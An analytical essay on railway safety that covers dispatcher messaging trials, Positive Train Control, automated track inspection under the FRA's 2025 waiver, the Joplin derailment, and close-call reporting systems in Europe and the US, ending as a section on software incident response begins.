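In *Impact of Data Link Technology on Railroad Dispatching Operations* (2004), Malsch, Sheridan and Multer tested digital messages on six professional dispatchers. Each dispatcher completed two one-hour trials in a simulator, using a different one of three systems each time: voice radio, digital messages to one recipient, or digital messages broadcast to a group. The digital systems looked like email, with ready-made messages that the dispatchers completed mostly by mouse.

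During each trial, dispatchers had to route 15 trains and handle 12 requests to close track for maintenance crews and bridge openings. They also had to warn trains about trespassers and about children throwing stones. The researchers counted a work crew as protected if the dispatcher granted its request and blocked the right section of track.

| Measure | Radio | One-to-one messages | Broadcast messages |
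|---|---|---|---|
| Trains warned of a hazard | 33% | 45% | 93% |
| Work crews protected | 64% | 94% | 97% |
| Average time for simple exchanges | 62 seconds | 111 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Average time to grant a track request | 463 seconds | 199 seconds | 197 seconds |

Dispatchers using the radio left 13 of 37 work crews unprotected, compared with 3 of 57 for the two digital systems combined. To grant a request by radio, a dispatcher had to hear the location correctly, dictate a permission form and check it as the worker read it back. With digital messages, the request stayed on the screen and the track map highlighted the section in yellow. Dispatchers also left 9% of radio messages unanswered, compared with 1% of one-to-one digital messages and none in the broadcast trials.

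The digital systems also brought new problems. The yellow highlight could hide the blue marking that showed whether a dispatcher had actually blocked the track, and this caused most of the remaining errors. Broadcasting let dispatchers warn many trains at once, but forgetting one message left several trains without a warning.

Simple exchanges, which included hazard warnings, took about two to two and a half times as long by digital message as by radio. If warnings were typical of this group, a train at 60 miles an hour would travel more than a mile and a half in the extra 99 seconds that broadcast digital messages took. The dispatchers wanted to keep the radio for emergencies and add digital messages for longer instructions.

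### What the experiment could measure

The study had only six dispatchers and four trials per system. Even so, three of the four safety comparisons with radio were statistically significant; the exception was train warnings with one-to-one messages. The systems did not differ significantly in how well dispatchers knew what was going on, how many trains ran late or how many track requests dispatchers granted. The differences in message times were significant, but the tests appear to have treated every exchange as independent, even though many could have come from the same slow dispatcher.

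Everyone who used the radio had already completed a digital trial, so lack of practice does not explain the radio's poor results. The heavy workload may explain some of those results. Malsch and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the number of track requests, and the dispatchers rated the radio trials 2.1 out of 7 for realism, mainly because no real territory was that busy. A shared channel works worst when many people need it at once, so digital messages might have less of an advantage on an ordinary day.

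The scoring of train warnings may also have favored the digital broadcast system. With radio, dispatchers seem to have received credit only for trains they called individually, though on a real railroad other crews in range might have overheard the first warning or the original report of trespassers. Another assumption was that recipients always acknowledged digital messages properly, whereas a real engineer might be watching the track and miss one. The gap between 33% and 93% is therefore probably too large. The result for work crews is more convincing because it depended on whether the dispatcher blocked the right track.

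The experiment could not measure what crews would lose by no longer overhearing each other, because no real crews took part. An experimenter and two assistants played the train crews, track workers and other dispatchers, working from computer-generated messages. Measuring the loss would require putting real engineers and track workers in linked simulators and asking them what they knew about nearby trains under each system.

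The experimenters staged radio conversations among the field staff that dispatchers could overhear, but the dispatchers did not appear to use them. Malsch and colleagues left open how much dispatchers would miss the party line. An hour on an invented territory may be too short for dispatchers to learn which remarks matter. They may also be able to do without overheard information when their screens are good enough.

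The dispatchers worried that track workers could misuse broadcast messages, as they could the radio, by learning where the trains were and then working on the track without permission. This complicates the case for sharing information, because the informal habit of listening that can make workers safer can also give them the confidence to break a rule that protects them.

Comparing real operations before and after a railroad changed systems would provide better evidence. *An Analysis of Freight Railroad Voice Communications*, by Chase, Multer and McInnis, contains baseline data from three large freight railroads that could serve as the "before" half. Researchers would also need to record accidents and near misses.

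### Positive Train Control and train crews

American railroads have also automated part of the teamwork inside the locomotive with Positive Train Control. This system brakes a train automatically if it is about to exceed a speed limit or go beyond the track it has permission to use. It can also stop a train from entering a work zone without permission, which protects track workers even if a message is lost.

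On a freight train, some of this used to be the conductor's job. Conductors remind engineers of upcoming signals and speed limits, and can pull the emergency brake. According to Roth and colleagues, conductors also do several things that Positive Train Control does not. They watch for trespassers and cars at crossings, explain a rule or a stretch of track to a less experienced engineer, help decide where to stop without blocking a road, and deal with unexpected breakdowns. On long, monotonous trips, the conductor and engineer keep each other awake.

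A railroad that fully replaced the conductor with the software would therefore lose some of this help, even if the engineer were as skilled as before. Even if both people stay, the conductor has less information for catching mistakes if only the engineer can see the display. The engineer may also make new kinds of errors while using the system.

These were largely predictions. The researchers interviewed conductors and other railroad staff in 2009 and 2010 to anticipate how the system might change their work, and did not compare crews' accident records from before and after its introduction. They expected the system to reduce the overall risk of accidents, so their concerns support designing it around the crew rather than doing without it.

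More recent work suggests the concern about undetected errors is reasonable. *Design, Development, and Evaluation of a Crew Resource Management* (2025), a paper on training rail crews to communicate and work together, cites simulator studies in which human errors went undetected, including mistakes in setting up equipment and switching between modes. Such training could teach a conductor to question an engineer's settings, but the conductor would still need to see them.

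## Automated track inspection on American railroads

Positive Train Control can stop a train from entering track it has no permission to use, but it can't detect whether the track is sound. American railroads use human inspectors for that, and now also sensors on trains. In December 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) let railroads that use these sensors cut human inspections by half.

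### What inspectors and machines look for

A track inspector usually drives a hi-rail truck, a road vehicle with extra wheels for running on track, and gets out to look at anything that worries him. He checks for rotten ties, loose fasteners, cracked rails, worn joints, blocked drainage and plants growing too close to the track. He also examines switches and the ballast, the crushed stone that holds the ties in place. Federal rules dating from 1971 require two inspections a week on most main lines.

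Automated track inspection (ATI) uses lasers and other sensors to measure track geometry, including the distance between the rails (gauge), how closely they follow their intended line (alignment) and the difference in their heights (crosslevel). BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, has a system that measures these every foot while a locomotive pulls an ordinary train, according to *Statement for the Record* (Jefferies, 2026), Senate testimony from the head of the Association of American Railroads (AAR).

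ATI can't detect a rotten tie directly, but it may detect the resulting change in track geometry. Mike Rush, also of the AAR, argued in The Gazette's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce track safety inspections* that if the parts of the track are working, the geometry will be right. For instance, a tie that no longer grips the rail lets the gauge widen. However, a person may notice the bad tie before the rail moves, and a cracked rail may break without shifting first.

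The inspectors' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), also argues from tacit knowledge. Roy Morrison, its safety director, told The Gazette that an inspector who covers the same track twice a week will often "spot a defect without even knowing what he's looking at yet". The inspector then gets out of the truck, takes measurements and works out what is wrong. This is close to Polanyi's account of recognizing a face. If the skill depends on familiarity with the track, fewer visits could weaken it as well as giving the inspector fewer chances to use it.

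The union's president called ATI "a glorified tape measure", which is a reasonable description of geometry systems, but railroads also use cameras to detect other problems. Jefferies said that BNSF's camera system, which uses AI to detect defects such as broken rails, found 1,900 of them on 160,000 miles of track in 2025. However, the FRA's new rules tie the cut in human inspections to geometry alone.

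### The Joplin derailment

On September 25, 2021, an Amtrak train carrying 165 people derailed at 77 miles an hour on a curve near Joplin, Montana. Three passengers died and 49 people needed treatment for injuries. In *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 7 on BNSF Railway Track* (2023), the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed a combination of worn rail, a bolted joint that sank under passing trains, unstable ground and a misaligned track. None of these conditions broke federal track standards on its own.

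The local inspector had noticed that the ride through the curve became rougher after BNSF installed the bolted joints in July, and he thought that someone should weld them. Two days before the accident, he drove over the curve with a supervisor and pointed out the joints, but they did not stop to look. The inspection record for that day lists no defects. He had made the required number of inspections that week, so the record was accurate as a compliance record, but it left out his concern.

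The inspector had not walked the curve since the fall of 2020. In September he worked an average of 13 hours a day, and on his last inspection of the curve he was responsible for 126.8 miles of track. The NTSB concluded that he probably had no time to walk it, and that if he had walked it recently, he would probably have seen the joints deteriorating. BNSF might then have made repairs in time. So the accident is poor evidence that railroads had lost their inspectors' knowledge. This inspector had it, but his workload kept him from following up on it, and his supervisor did not act on his warning.

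Four months before the accident, researchers had drawn attention to this kind of pressure in *Reducing Hazards Associated with Visual and Automation-Aided Track Inspections* (France, Melnik and colleagues, 2021), a study for the FRA. They interviewed inspectors and managers at three passenger railroads and urged railroads to manage how production demands and scarce resources affect inspection, with or without automation.

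Automated measurements did not prevent the accident either. Geometry cars ran over the curve five times between July 17 and September 1 and found no defects. On September 20, a locomotive passed with a monitor that senses how the vehicle moves on the track, and it also detected nothing wrong. Video from passing trains suggests that the track shifted sideways on the day of the accident. It was less than an inch out of line at 1:30 p.m. and about 2.9 inches out at 1:42. The Amtrak train derailed at 3:56.

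Weekly or monthly inspections could not be relied on to catch such a sudden change. The NTSB therefore recommended that large freight railroads and intercity passenger railroads put monitors on every train, and slow trains down after a critical alert until someone has walked the track. It also wrote that automated inspections should not "supplant an inspector physically examining a track", and criticized BNSF for letting its inspector work such long hours.

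The NTSB also wanted to replace some of the inspectors' judgment with a written rule. Since 1979 it has asked the FRA for clearer requirements on flaws that are acceptable separately but dangerous together. It found that without defined limits, decisions depend on "experience and opinion" and vary across the industry. With such limits, an inspector who senses that several small flaws add up to a danger would have a standard to cite when his supervisor wants to drive on.

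### The waiver of December 2025

In 2018, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began approving tests that combined automated track inspection (ATI) with fewer visual inspections. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports that in BNSF's pilot, the rate of geometry defects fell by 63% on its main route between Los Angeles and Chicago. This suggests that frequent measurement leads railroads to repair more geometry defects. The figure is weaker evidence that fewer visual inspections are safe, because it doesn't cover rotten ties or cracked rails. Norfolk Southern told the FRA that in its own test, track conditions that ATI can't measure also improved, because inspectors had more time for them.

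An advisory committee of railroads, unions and others reviewed the tests but could not agree on what to do. *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), a rule the FRA proposed that October, would require geometry measurements at set intervals. In April 2025, the AAR asked for a waiver from the rules on visual inspection. The FRA (2025) granted a stricter version of the waiver on December 5.

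| | What the AAR requested | What the FRA allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a month | One a week |
| Automated geometry runs | One a month | One a month |
| Time to protect trains from a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to protect trains from a severe geometry defect | 48 hours | Immediately |
| Return to two visual inspections a week if geometry gets too bad | After two months over a limit | From the next inspection week |

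Federal rules sort track into classes by how fast trains may run on it, with stricter standards for faster track. Under the waiver, a geometry defect is a deviation large enough that the track meets only the standard for a lower class. The defect is severe if the track drops two or more classes. A railroad may have at most 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 severe ones per 100 miles tested. If it exceeds either limit, it must return to the old inspection frequency until it meets both again.

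Each railroad chooses how to group its routes when it calculates these rates, and a larger group can have more defects without exceeding the limit. According to figures from the BMWED, Union Pacific divided about 2,200 miles of track into ten groups, averaging 220 miles each. One severe defect in a group that size gives a rate of 0.45, more than four times the limit. BNSF divided nearly 24,000 miles into two territories. If they are about the same size and BNSF calculates one rate for each, each could have 11 severe defects in a single monthly run without exceeding the limit, even if all 11 were on one short branch.

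The FRA foresaw at least one way to manipulate the inspection results. A railroad could impose a temporary speed limit just before the measuring run, so that the track only had to meet a lower standard, and lift the limit afterward without repairing anything. The FRA forbids this and can ask for repair records. It allows a temporary limit that stays until the repair is done, since that protects trains.

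A more basic weakness is that both limits cover only track geometry. If fasteners loosen and ties rot, a railroad can keep the lower inspection frequency until the damage affects the track's shape. Railroads must report the defects their inspectors find each month and any derailment within 24 hours. The FRA can pause the waiver even for a railroad that meets every condition. But only the geometry limits trigger an automatic return to two inspections a week, so for other dangers someone at the FRA has to study the reports and decide to act.

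The FRA still relies on inspectors' judgment. In a 2026 rule on track geometry, it said it expects inspectors to protect trains from a flaw that is still within the legal limit if they fear it will get worse before the next inspection. Inspectors who visit once a week instead of every three or four days have to predict further ahead.

### How long a defect goes unnoticed

A simple model shows what the railroads gain and lose by this exchange. Suppose that inspections take place every T days and that each has a chance p of detecting a particular defect. If the defect appears at a random time, the next inspection is T/2 days away on average. It takes 1/p inspections on average to detect the defect, so after the first one there are on average 1/p − 1 further waits of T days. Adding these together gives:

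Average delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing a loose fastener on each inspection, it goes unnoticed for an average of 5.25 days with two inspections a week (T = 3.5) and 10.5 days with one. The monthly machine run doesn't shorten this delay if the fastener doesn't affect the track geometry.

If an inspector notices a slight widening of the gauge only 5% of the time, two inspections a week find it after about 68 days on average, and one a week after 136.5 days. A machine that runs every 30 days and always detects it takes 15 days on average. For this defect, the waiver is a large improvement even though people inspect the track half as often, so the union and the railroads can both be right about different defects.

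In the model, the delay also depends heavily on the inspector's skill. If weekly visits made him less familiar with the track and his chance of noticing the fastener fell from 50% to 40%, the delay would rise from 10.5 days to 14. If he instead used the time saved to walk the difficult stretches and his chance rose to 80%, the delay would fall to 5.25 days, the same as under the old rule. The result therefore depends largely on whether the railroad gives him that time or assigns him more track. The waiver sets no limit on how much track one person covers, which was the problem at Joplin.

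The real delays could be longer because the model treats inspections as independent, whereas a person who misses a crack on Monday may miss it again on Thursday for the same reason. They could also be shorter, because many defects become easier to see as they grow. The average delay matters less than whether someone finds the defect before it becomes dangerous. An extra five days may be harmless for a slowly rotting tie, but even one day would have been too long at Joplin.

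### Two ways of counting defects

Union Pacific began using the waiver on March 29, 2026, and BNSF followed a week later on part of its network. By August, CSX and Norfolk Southern were using it too. The union and the railroads soon published results that seem to contradict each other.

In *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), a June letter, the BMWED wrote that people found about 3,573 defects in the first month and ATI found about 454. The first-month figures for BNSF and Union Pacific on the union's website add up to only 3,170 defects found by people and 247 by ATI. The website doesn't explain the difference, but by either count people found many times more defects than ATI.

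Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reported in September that ATI had found more than 200 geometry defects on its waiver routes since March, five times as many as visual inspections had. Union Pacific counts only geometry defects, which ATI measures, whereas the union counts every type of defect, including those ATI was not designed to detect.

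The BMWED's own summary of the data that the two railroads submitted before they started supports both claims:

| | BNSF | Union Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| All defects found by people | 7,142 | 645 |
| Geometry defects found by people | 156 | 16 |
| Defects found by ATI | 719 | 35 |

People found about 10 times as many defects as automated track inspection (ATI) at BNSF and 18 times as many at Union Pacific. But if all the defects ATI found were geometry defects, it found 4.6 times as many geometry defects as people did at BNSF and 2.2 times as many at Union Pacific. The union also says the records show that ATI detected some defects more than once, which may have inflated its totals.

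These ratios are far below the figure the railroads cited to promote the waiver. The AAR's *ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) claimed that ATI found 200 times more defects than visual inspection. The union's slogan that people alone can detect 74% of track defects is also misleading, because elsewhere on the same web page the figure refers to defects that inspectors found, which excludes any detected only by a machine.

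Counts also don't measure severity. Union Pacific says routine maintenance could safely fix 96% of the defects its inspectors found on waiver routes. That is a fair objection to the union's totals, though the other 4% could still matter more than a larger number of minor geometry defects. At BNSF, ATI found 10 severe geometry defects, while people found at least 42. People may have found some of them on crossovers and diverging routes, which the waiver does not require ATI to cover. But if many were on the main track, ATI missed the kind of defects it should detect best.

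The union also objects that inspectors found defects on track that ATI had already covered. This is little evidence against ATI if the defect was a loose fastener or appeared after the machine passed, but a geometry defect that was already there would count against it. A regulator could check by comparing the location and date of each geometry defect with the original measurements, but the union says the railroads left those measurements out of their initial submissions. BNSF also reported leaving more than 1,000 miles untested in the first month, and Union Pacific more than 100.

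### Derailments under the waiver

Derailments should be a better guide to safety than defect counts, which are only a proxy. The BMWED reported three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver routes in just over a month, while Union Pacific reported no track-caused derailments there through early September. Both reports can be true, because trains also derail when a wheel fails or a crew makes a mistake, and the union did not say what caused the three derailments.

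Union Pacific's count of zero track-caused derailments on its waiver routes is also weak evidence of safety. The NTSB counted 97 such derailments on US main lines in 2021. The waiver routes cover about 1,364 miles, or roughly 1% of a national network of around 140,000 miles. At the 2021 rate, they would have about one track-caused derailment a year, or 0.4 in the roughly five months that Union Pacific reported on. Even if the waiver had made no difference, the chance of seeing none in that period would be about two in three. A moderate rise in risk would be just as hard to detect.

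It is also unclear how far Union Pacific has cut visual inspections. The union says it received confirmation that the railroad had gone down to one a week. Union Pacific says it inspects more than the waiver requires, and that inspection coverage rose from 17,000 track miles in March to 29,000 in June. The June figure works out to about three inspections a week if it refers to visual inspections of the waiver routes, but it may include automated runs or other routes. If inspectors are out as often as before, the results show the benefit of adding machines but don't show whether it is safe to cut visual inspections. The FRA made the same point in its waiver letter, and it requires railroads to report each month how far they have reduced visual inspections.

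Trains derailed near Altoona, Pennsylvania, four times in 2026, twice after the waiver took effect on that line on August 2. But Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automated track inspection only as a supplement (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). If so, fewer inspections can't have caused the two later derailments.

Human inspection can also fail at the tasks it is supposed to do best, such as spotting missing screws. In February 2026, a commuter train derailed outside Toronto's Union Station because screws were missing from the track. According to a report released by the transit agency Metrolinx and described in *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (Loriggio, 2026), screws were loose, missing or degraded across nine ties in a row. The rail had also shifted by about 3.5 centimeters,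 which a machine might have measured.

The FRA promised to publish the railroads' monthly reports with its own analysis. That analysis does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, so the public has mostly had to rely on a union defending its members' jobs and on railroads that save money by inspecting less. So far there is no good evidence that the waiver has made track more dangerous or that inspectors have become worse at their work. The FRA could test for a loss of skill by sending its own inspectors over the same track soon after the railroads' inspectors and comparing the results. If the railroads' inspectors began to miss more after a year of weekly visits, Morrison's argument about familiarity would have some direct support.

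### The Secure Tracks Act

The union wants Congress to restore the old frequency. The bipartisan Secure Tracks Act would require two visual inspections a week on main lines of Class 3 or higher. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026), which contains the Act's text, would also require geometry runs up to four times a year on most busy main lines.

This would halve the delay for the loose fastener. It could lengthen the delay for the gauge defect, because a machine that runs four times a year finds a defect after 46 days on average, compared with 15 days for a monthly run. Railroads could still run the machines more often than the law required, but they would no longer need monthly runs to qualify for fewer visual inspections. A law that required two visual inspections a week and monthly geometry runs would do better on both defects but cost more.

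The bill would also forbid any waiver of a federal rail safety rule if the alternative inspection method "fails to identify or detect all defect conditions". Geometry measurement could never meet that standard, and it is hard to think of a single method that could. Jefferies told the Senate that banning waivers would make railroads less safe by limiting their use of new technology. That overstates the case against the inspection requirement, since railroads can run ATI without a waiver. It is a stronger objection to the ban, which could block a combination of methods that finds more defects overall but misses one type.

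On May 21, 2026, the House transportation committee voted 35–31 to add the text to a large transportation bill, the BUILD America 250 Act (AMPO's *Amendment Tracker BUILD America 250 Act*, 2026). The committee then approved the whole bill 62–2 (APTA's *H.R. 8870, The BUILD America 250 Act Public Transportation Amendments Adopted*, 2026). But the full House had not voted on it by November, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely before the new Congress arrives in January. The committee's likely next chairman, Rick Larsen, wants to start from the same bill in 2027, so the inspection requirement could return.

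The waiver remains in force until December 2030 unless the FRA changes or withdraws it. The agency plans to use the first year's results to decide whether railroads may cut visual inspections further.

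## Safety reporting and driver monitoring on European railways

The Joplin inspector's concern about the track never reached the inspection record. Railways depend on warnings like his, and many now have formal systems for managing safety and collecting reports of danger. Research from Norway, Sweden and Britain shows why some warnings never enter these systems and why managers ignore others.

### How Norway's railway experts lost influence

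In *When safety science meets the practitioners*, Almklov, Rosness and Størkersen asked whether safety science can push aside the practical knowledge it is supposed to add to. For railways, they used histories, accident reports, rulebooks and interviews. For shipping, they used two projects that included interviews with about 80 seamen and some 300 hours of observation on cargo ships.

Until the 1990s, safety at the Norwegian State Railways depended on detailed traffic rules developed from experience and past accidents. Much of the safety knowledge was therefore already in writing, but it was specific to railways. Employees had to master the rules to become drivers or dispatchers. The head of the safety office reported directly to the managing director.

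In 1993, the company appointed a director of health, safety and environment and moved the head of the safety office two levels down. A separate regulator followed in 1996. It initially hired only two people with a background in railway safety, and many of its staff came from the oil industry. It mainly audited whether companies had a safety management system, a set of general procedures for setting goals, assigning responsibility and analyzing risks. Almklov and colleagues point out that one official description of safety management on the railways would apply equally well to an oil platform.

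They explain the experts' loss of influence as a "model monopoly", in which one side in a discussion controls which concepts count as relevant, so the other side can know a great deal and still lose the argument. Audits strengthen this effect, because an auditor can easily check that a procedure exists but not that an expert's judgment is sound. Consultants may also prefer standard systems, which take less work to adapt. In shipping, the five companies that certified safety systems also helped design them. One captain's safety manual started at about 43 pages and grew until he no longer knew how long it was.

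On January 4, 2000, a train collision at Åsta killed 19 people. The line had no automatic train control, which stops a train if the driver fails to brake for a red signal. The head of the traffic safety office had warned senior managers about this in two meetings in 1995 and in memos in 1996 and 1997, but they did not act. The managing director later said he could not remember receiving the 1996 memo. Almklov and colleagues suggest that the head of the office might have had more success if he had kept his old position.

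That is plausible but hard to prove, and the public inquiry concluded almost the opposite. It blamed the rail administration for too little safety management, since nobody had analyzed or followed up on known problems. A working system for tracking risks might have forced someone to answer the memos. On both accounts, the organization had the knowledge it needed in writing, but the man who supplied it could not get anyone to act on it.

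Risk analyses did some good by leading managers to clarify responsibilities before reorganizations and to change the layout of new stations. But when a team tried to rewrite the traffic rules starting from general risk analysis, its members did not trust the method to keep trains safe. They went back to the existing rules and to railway knowledge, and used risk analysis to check the results.

The study does not show whether accidents rose, because Almklov and colleagues did not assess the overall effect on safety. They also say that staff still needed their local knowledge to run trains and ships safely, so that knowledge had lost status but had not necessarily gone out of use.

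### Close calls that Swedish technicians did not report

For *Incident reporting or storytelling?*, Sanne (2008) spent five months with Swedish railway workers, then held interviews and focus groups, to find out why maintenance technicians reported so few close calls. In 2002, a supervisor complained that the technicians had reported fewer incidents than accidents, although close calls should be far more common. One technician answered that it was hard to know what counted as an incident "if nothing happens".

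Technicians did tell each other about such events. Sanne describes three involving a man he calls Stellan. In January 2000, Stellan and a colleague were looking for a fault in a track circuit, the electrical system that detects trains. Technicians can usually protect themselves by clipping the two rails together, which turns the signals red, but that would have hidden the fault. They relied on the dispatcher, who had told trains to slow down. When the fault disappeared by itself, the dispatcher lifted the speed limit without telling them, because he expected them to call before they walked onto the track. A train came up behind them at normal speed, and they jumped clear.

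The two men reported the incident. Stellan said they had been too eager to get the trains running and had misunderstood the dispatcher. A safety officer concluded that they had broken the rules by not having the track closed, and asked whether they knew the regulations. The dispatch center did not investigate. The safety officer was right that they had broken the rule, but only Stellan's account explained why two experienced men had done so.

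In September 2002, a train passed Stellan and Sanne about ten seconds after a colleague shouted a warning. Stellan had again assumed that the dispatcher would slow the trains. Neither technician considered this an incident, so nobody reported it, and half a year later Stellan had trouble remembering it. With good reports of both events, the company could have noticed that technicians were making a dangerous assumption about dispatchers. It had a report of only the earlier event, which it had closed as rule-breaking.

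The other unreported event was more embarrassing. Stellan and a man from another workplace were using straps laid across the rails to straighten trackside cabinets, and they had not had the track closed. A train appeared from behind a hill and sent the straps flying as the two men threw themselves aside. Managers learned that a train had hit something, but not who had been there or why.

The technicians' stories included motives and misunderstandings that the official response left out, and newcomers learned from them to be careful. But only people within earshot heard them, as with the radio talk that American dispatchers overheard. The technicians also tended to blame carelessness or outsiders. Stellan's team, for example, put most of the blame for the straps on the man from the other workplace. The stories rarely covered causes from distant offices, such as schedules that leave too little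 time for work on the track.

Sanne therefore wants reporting systems that build on storytelling. He cites a British hospital department where anesthetists filled in a form and then described the event at a meeting, often adding details missing from the form. They used this system routinely but were reluctant to report to a hospital-wide one, because they did not trust outsiders to understand their decisions.

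The Swedish study offers no sign that reporting forms erased what technicians knew, since technicians kept telling stories alongside the forms. The problem was that the company never heard most of these stories. After it introduced a more sophisticated computer system in 2003, reports about train traffic increased, but reports about dangers to the workers themselves did not.

### British drivers who quote the rulebook

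*The eyes and ears of the railway* (Fisher and Chung, 2026) draws on 46 interviews with train drivers and managers at several British companies and on observations of simulator training. Drivers work under close electronic monitoring. They must keep a foot on a pedal and press a button within seconds of a buzzer, or the train stops. Managers also review "driver downloads", which record the train's movements, including the time of every stop and departure. They use the downloads to check punctuality as well as safety, because companies can face fines for delays.

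Drivers also rely on knowledge that a download does not contain. The download may show that a driver slowed down, but not what he felt or heard. Drivers learn each route under supervision and come to know it by feel. One driver said that on familiar track "you'll get a bump and you'll think—that's not right". In autumn, drivers listen for the clunk of wheels locking on fallen leaves.

When something goes wrong, the company's control room often presses drivers to keep going. One driver said that he quotes the national rulebook and asks the controller to confirm the order to break it, and that nine times out of ten the controller makes a phone call and backs down. When the doors of another driver's train had opened on the wrong side, control said that the problem was solved. The driver called the signaler, who works for the publicly owned Network Rail and is less concerned about fines. The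 signaler agreed that the train should not continue, and it went out of service.

In these cases, a formal rule protected the driver's judgment, because a controller can dismiss a driver's unease more easily than a rule they both have to follow. The investigators of the Joplin accident wanted something similar for American track inspectors. The type of rule probably matters. Britain's rulebook deals with specific railway situations, so drivers often know it better than controllers do. In Norway, general principles of safety management favored outside specialists.

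British drivers also have secure, fairly well-paid jobs, and about 96% belong to the union ASLEF. A worker without that protection might quote the same rule and be punished for it. The study also relies heavily on drivers' own accounts, and does not count how often they refused instructions or were right to refuse.

Britain's railways ranked safest in Europe on a broad measure of deaths and serious injuries, according to official statistics that Fisher and Chung cite. The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from RAIB, the country's rail accident investigator, says the railway has become safer over 20 years by "virtually all significant measures". The regulator, ORR, described overall outcomes in 2025–26 as "broadly stable". These records show that close monitoring is compatible with a very safe railway, but not how much drivers' judgment or electronic monitoring contributed to that safety.

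However, monitoring has not made drivers fully open with their employers. They share lessons from their mistakes with drivers at other companies, but one said they were "not so keen on sharing our mistakes with management".

### When a story becomes a record

Companies have a new reason to collect such stories. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that AI systems often make mistakes because organizations give them a rule without the cases in which it failed. In their example, a customer service rule is to show sympathy before discussing a solution, but one customer kept asking how much his refund would be and grew more frustrated with every sympathetic reply. If the company records that failure alongside the rule, an AI system can first check what the customer wants.

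Safety reporting depends on people being willing to describe their failures. The story of the straps is a useful warning among colleagues, but it could become evidence against Stellan if it were kept in a permanent database with a date and a name. Li and Zhao warn that making failure stories durable, attributable and machine-readable may therefore discourage people from telling them.

Their paper is conceptual, but the Swedish focus group provides a small example. When Stellan started talking about the straps, his colleagues laughed, and one told Sanne to turn off the tape recorder. Stellan agreed, then told the story anyway. He told it to a researcher he had come to know, but he had kept it from his managers.

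Silence can also make an AI system look more reliable than it is. If staff stop reporting surprising failures, the system may seem to have learned all the important exceptions, which Li and Zhao call "silence-induced false stability". Suppose each case has an independent chance p of revealing a new exception. The probability that T cases in a row reveal none is:

(1 − p)^T

After 100 such cases, one can be 95% confident that p is at most about 3%. But if staff report only one in five of the new exceptions they see, the same 100 cases are compatible with a p of about 15%, and one cannot tell from the records alone whether staff are underreporting.

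Li and Zhao suggest several safeguards but do not test them. An organization could store the original stories separately from the general lessons, limit who can read the stories, and keep them out of performance and disciplinary files.

### Confidential reporting

Railways have long used safeguards of this kind. British workers can take concerns to CIRAS, a confidential reporting service. CIRAS says that train crew were its largest group of reporters in 2025–26, as in the previous two years, and that the number of them raising concerns rose considerably. The most common theme was local practice that departed from company rules or the national rulebook. One case that CIRAS (2026) lists as closed was a concern that drivers were doing a task without training. Such reports can reveal differences between procedures and how work is actually done that a compliance record would not show. But more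 reports could mean more trust or more problems, and the figures do not show whether the service has reduced accidents.

The evidence is better for the American Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began piloting in 2007. Employees now send reports to NASA, which protects their identity. A team from the union, management and the FRA then looks for causes and suggests remedies. The SMART Union explained to its members that the pilot at Union Pacific protected employees who reported a close call from company discipline and federal enforcement, even if they had broken a rule.

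*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) reports on a 12-year project at four pilot sites. Derailments fell at three sites and injuries at one, while safety culture improved at all four. Derailments due to human factors fell by 41% at one site. At another, derailments fell by 30%, but that figure covers only periods when employees used the program heavily. Disciplinary hearings fell at two sites, perhaps partly because the program protects people who report. Railroads that volunteer for such a program may also be improving safety in other ways, so the program's own effect is uncertain. Even so, the results count against the idea that recording close calls in itself makes railways less safe.

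Confidentiality has been hard to guarantee. In *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) list reporters' confidentiality at smaller railroads and a lack of detail in reports among the program's weaknesses. These two problems are probably connected, because the details that make a report useful can also identify the person who filed it.

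The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) found the same problems at a large freight railroad that tried the program at three terminals. Employees doubted that their reports would stay confidential and often wrote too little for easy analysis. The review team at each terminal knew the site well enough to fill some gaps, but the lessons tended to stay there, as they had in Sweden. One team corrected outdated terminology at its own terminal but had not proposed a wider fix, though it agreed, when researchers asked, that other locations probably had the same problem.

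The evaluation concludes that trust grows as employees see that their colleagues are not punished and that reports lead to improvements. This takes time, but the railroad originally planned to run the pilot for only a year. Stellan's first report had the opposite effect, because he was asked in response whether he knew the rules.

Confidentiality also does not help with events that people do not recognize as worth reporting. Sanne cites a study at a Dutch chemical plant where 21 employees noted 33 of their own errors, only five of which would have entered the plant's existing reporting system. The employees would have left out the others mostly because they thought the errors had no lasting consequences, taught them nothing new or were not relevant, not out of fear or shame.

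Electronic monitoring could make anonymity harder to protect. If a driver confidentially reported stopping past the end of a platform, the company could search its driver downloads for trains that had done so at that station. None of these studies reports such a search, but AI could make one quick and easy. A company that wants candid reports would need to rule out such searches in advance.

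## Outage metrics, runbooks and AI responders in software operations

The Swedish track technicians told each other about close calls that their company never heard about. Software companies try to get such stories into writing by reviewing serious failures, ideally without punishing anyone. Their systems also keep detailed logs, which AI tools now search for the cause of a failure.

### How engineers handle an outage

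The response to an outage usually begins when monitoring software detects a problem, such as a website returning too many errors, and sends an alert to the engineer on call. She looks at dashboards, which graph measurements such as traffic and errors, and at logs, the time-stamped records that programs write as they run. If the failure is familiar, there may be a runbook, a set of written steps for dealing with it. If she can't fix the problem quickly, she opens an incident channel, a chat room for people from all the teams involved. Google's *Incident Response* recommends a clear line of command, defined roles and a running record of what people try. Days or weeks later, the company holds a review called a postmortem, often a one-hour meeting that leads to a written report.

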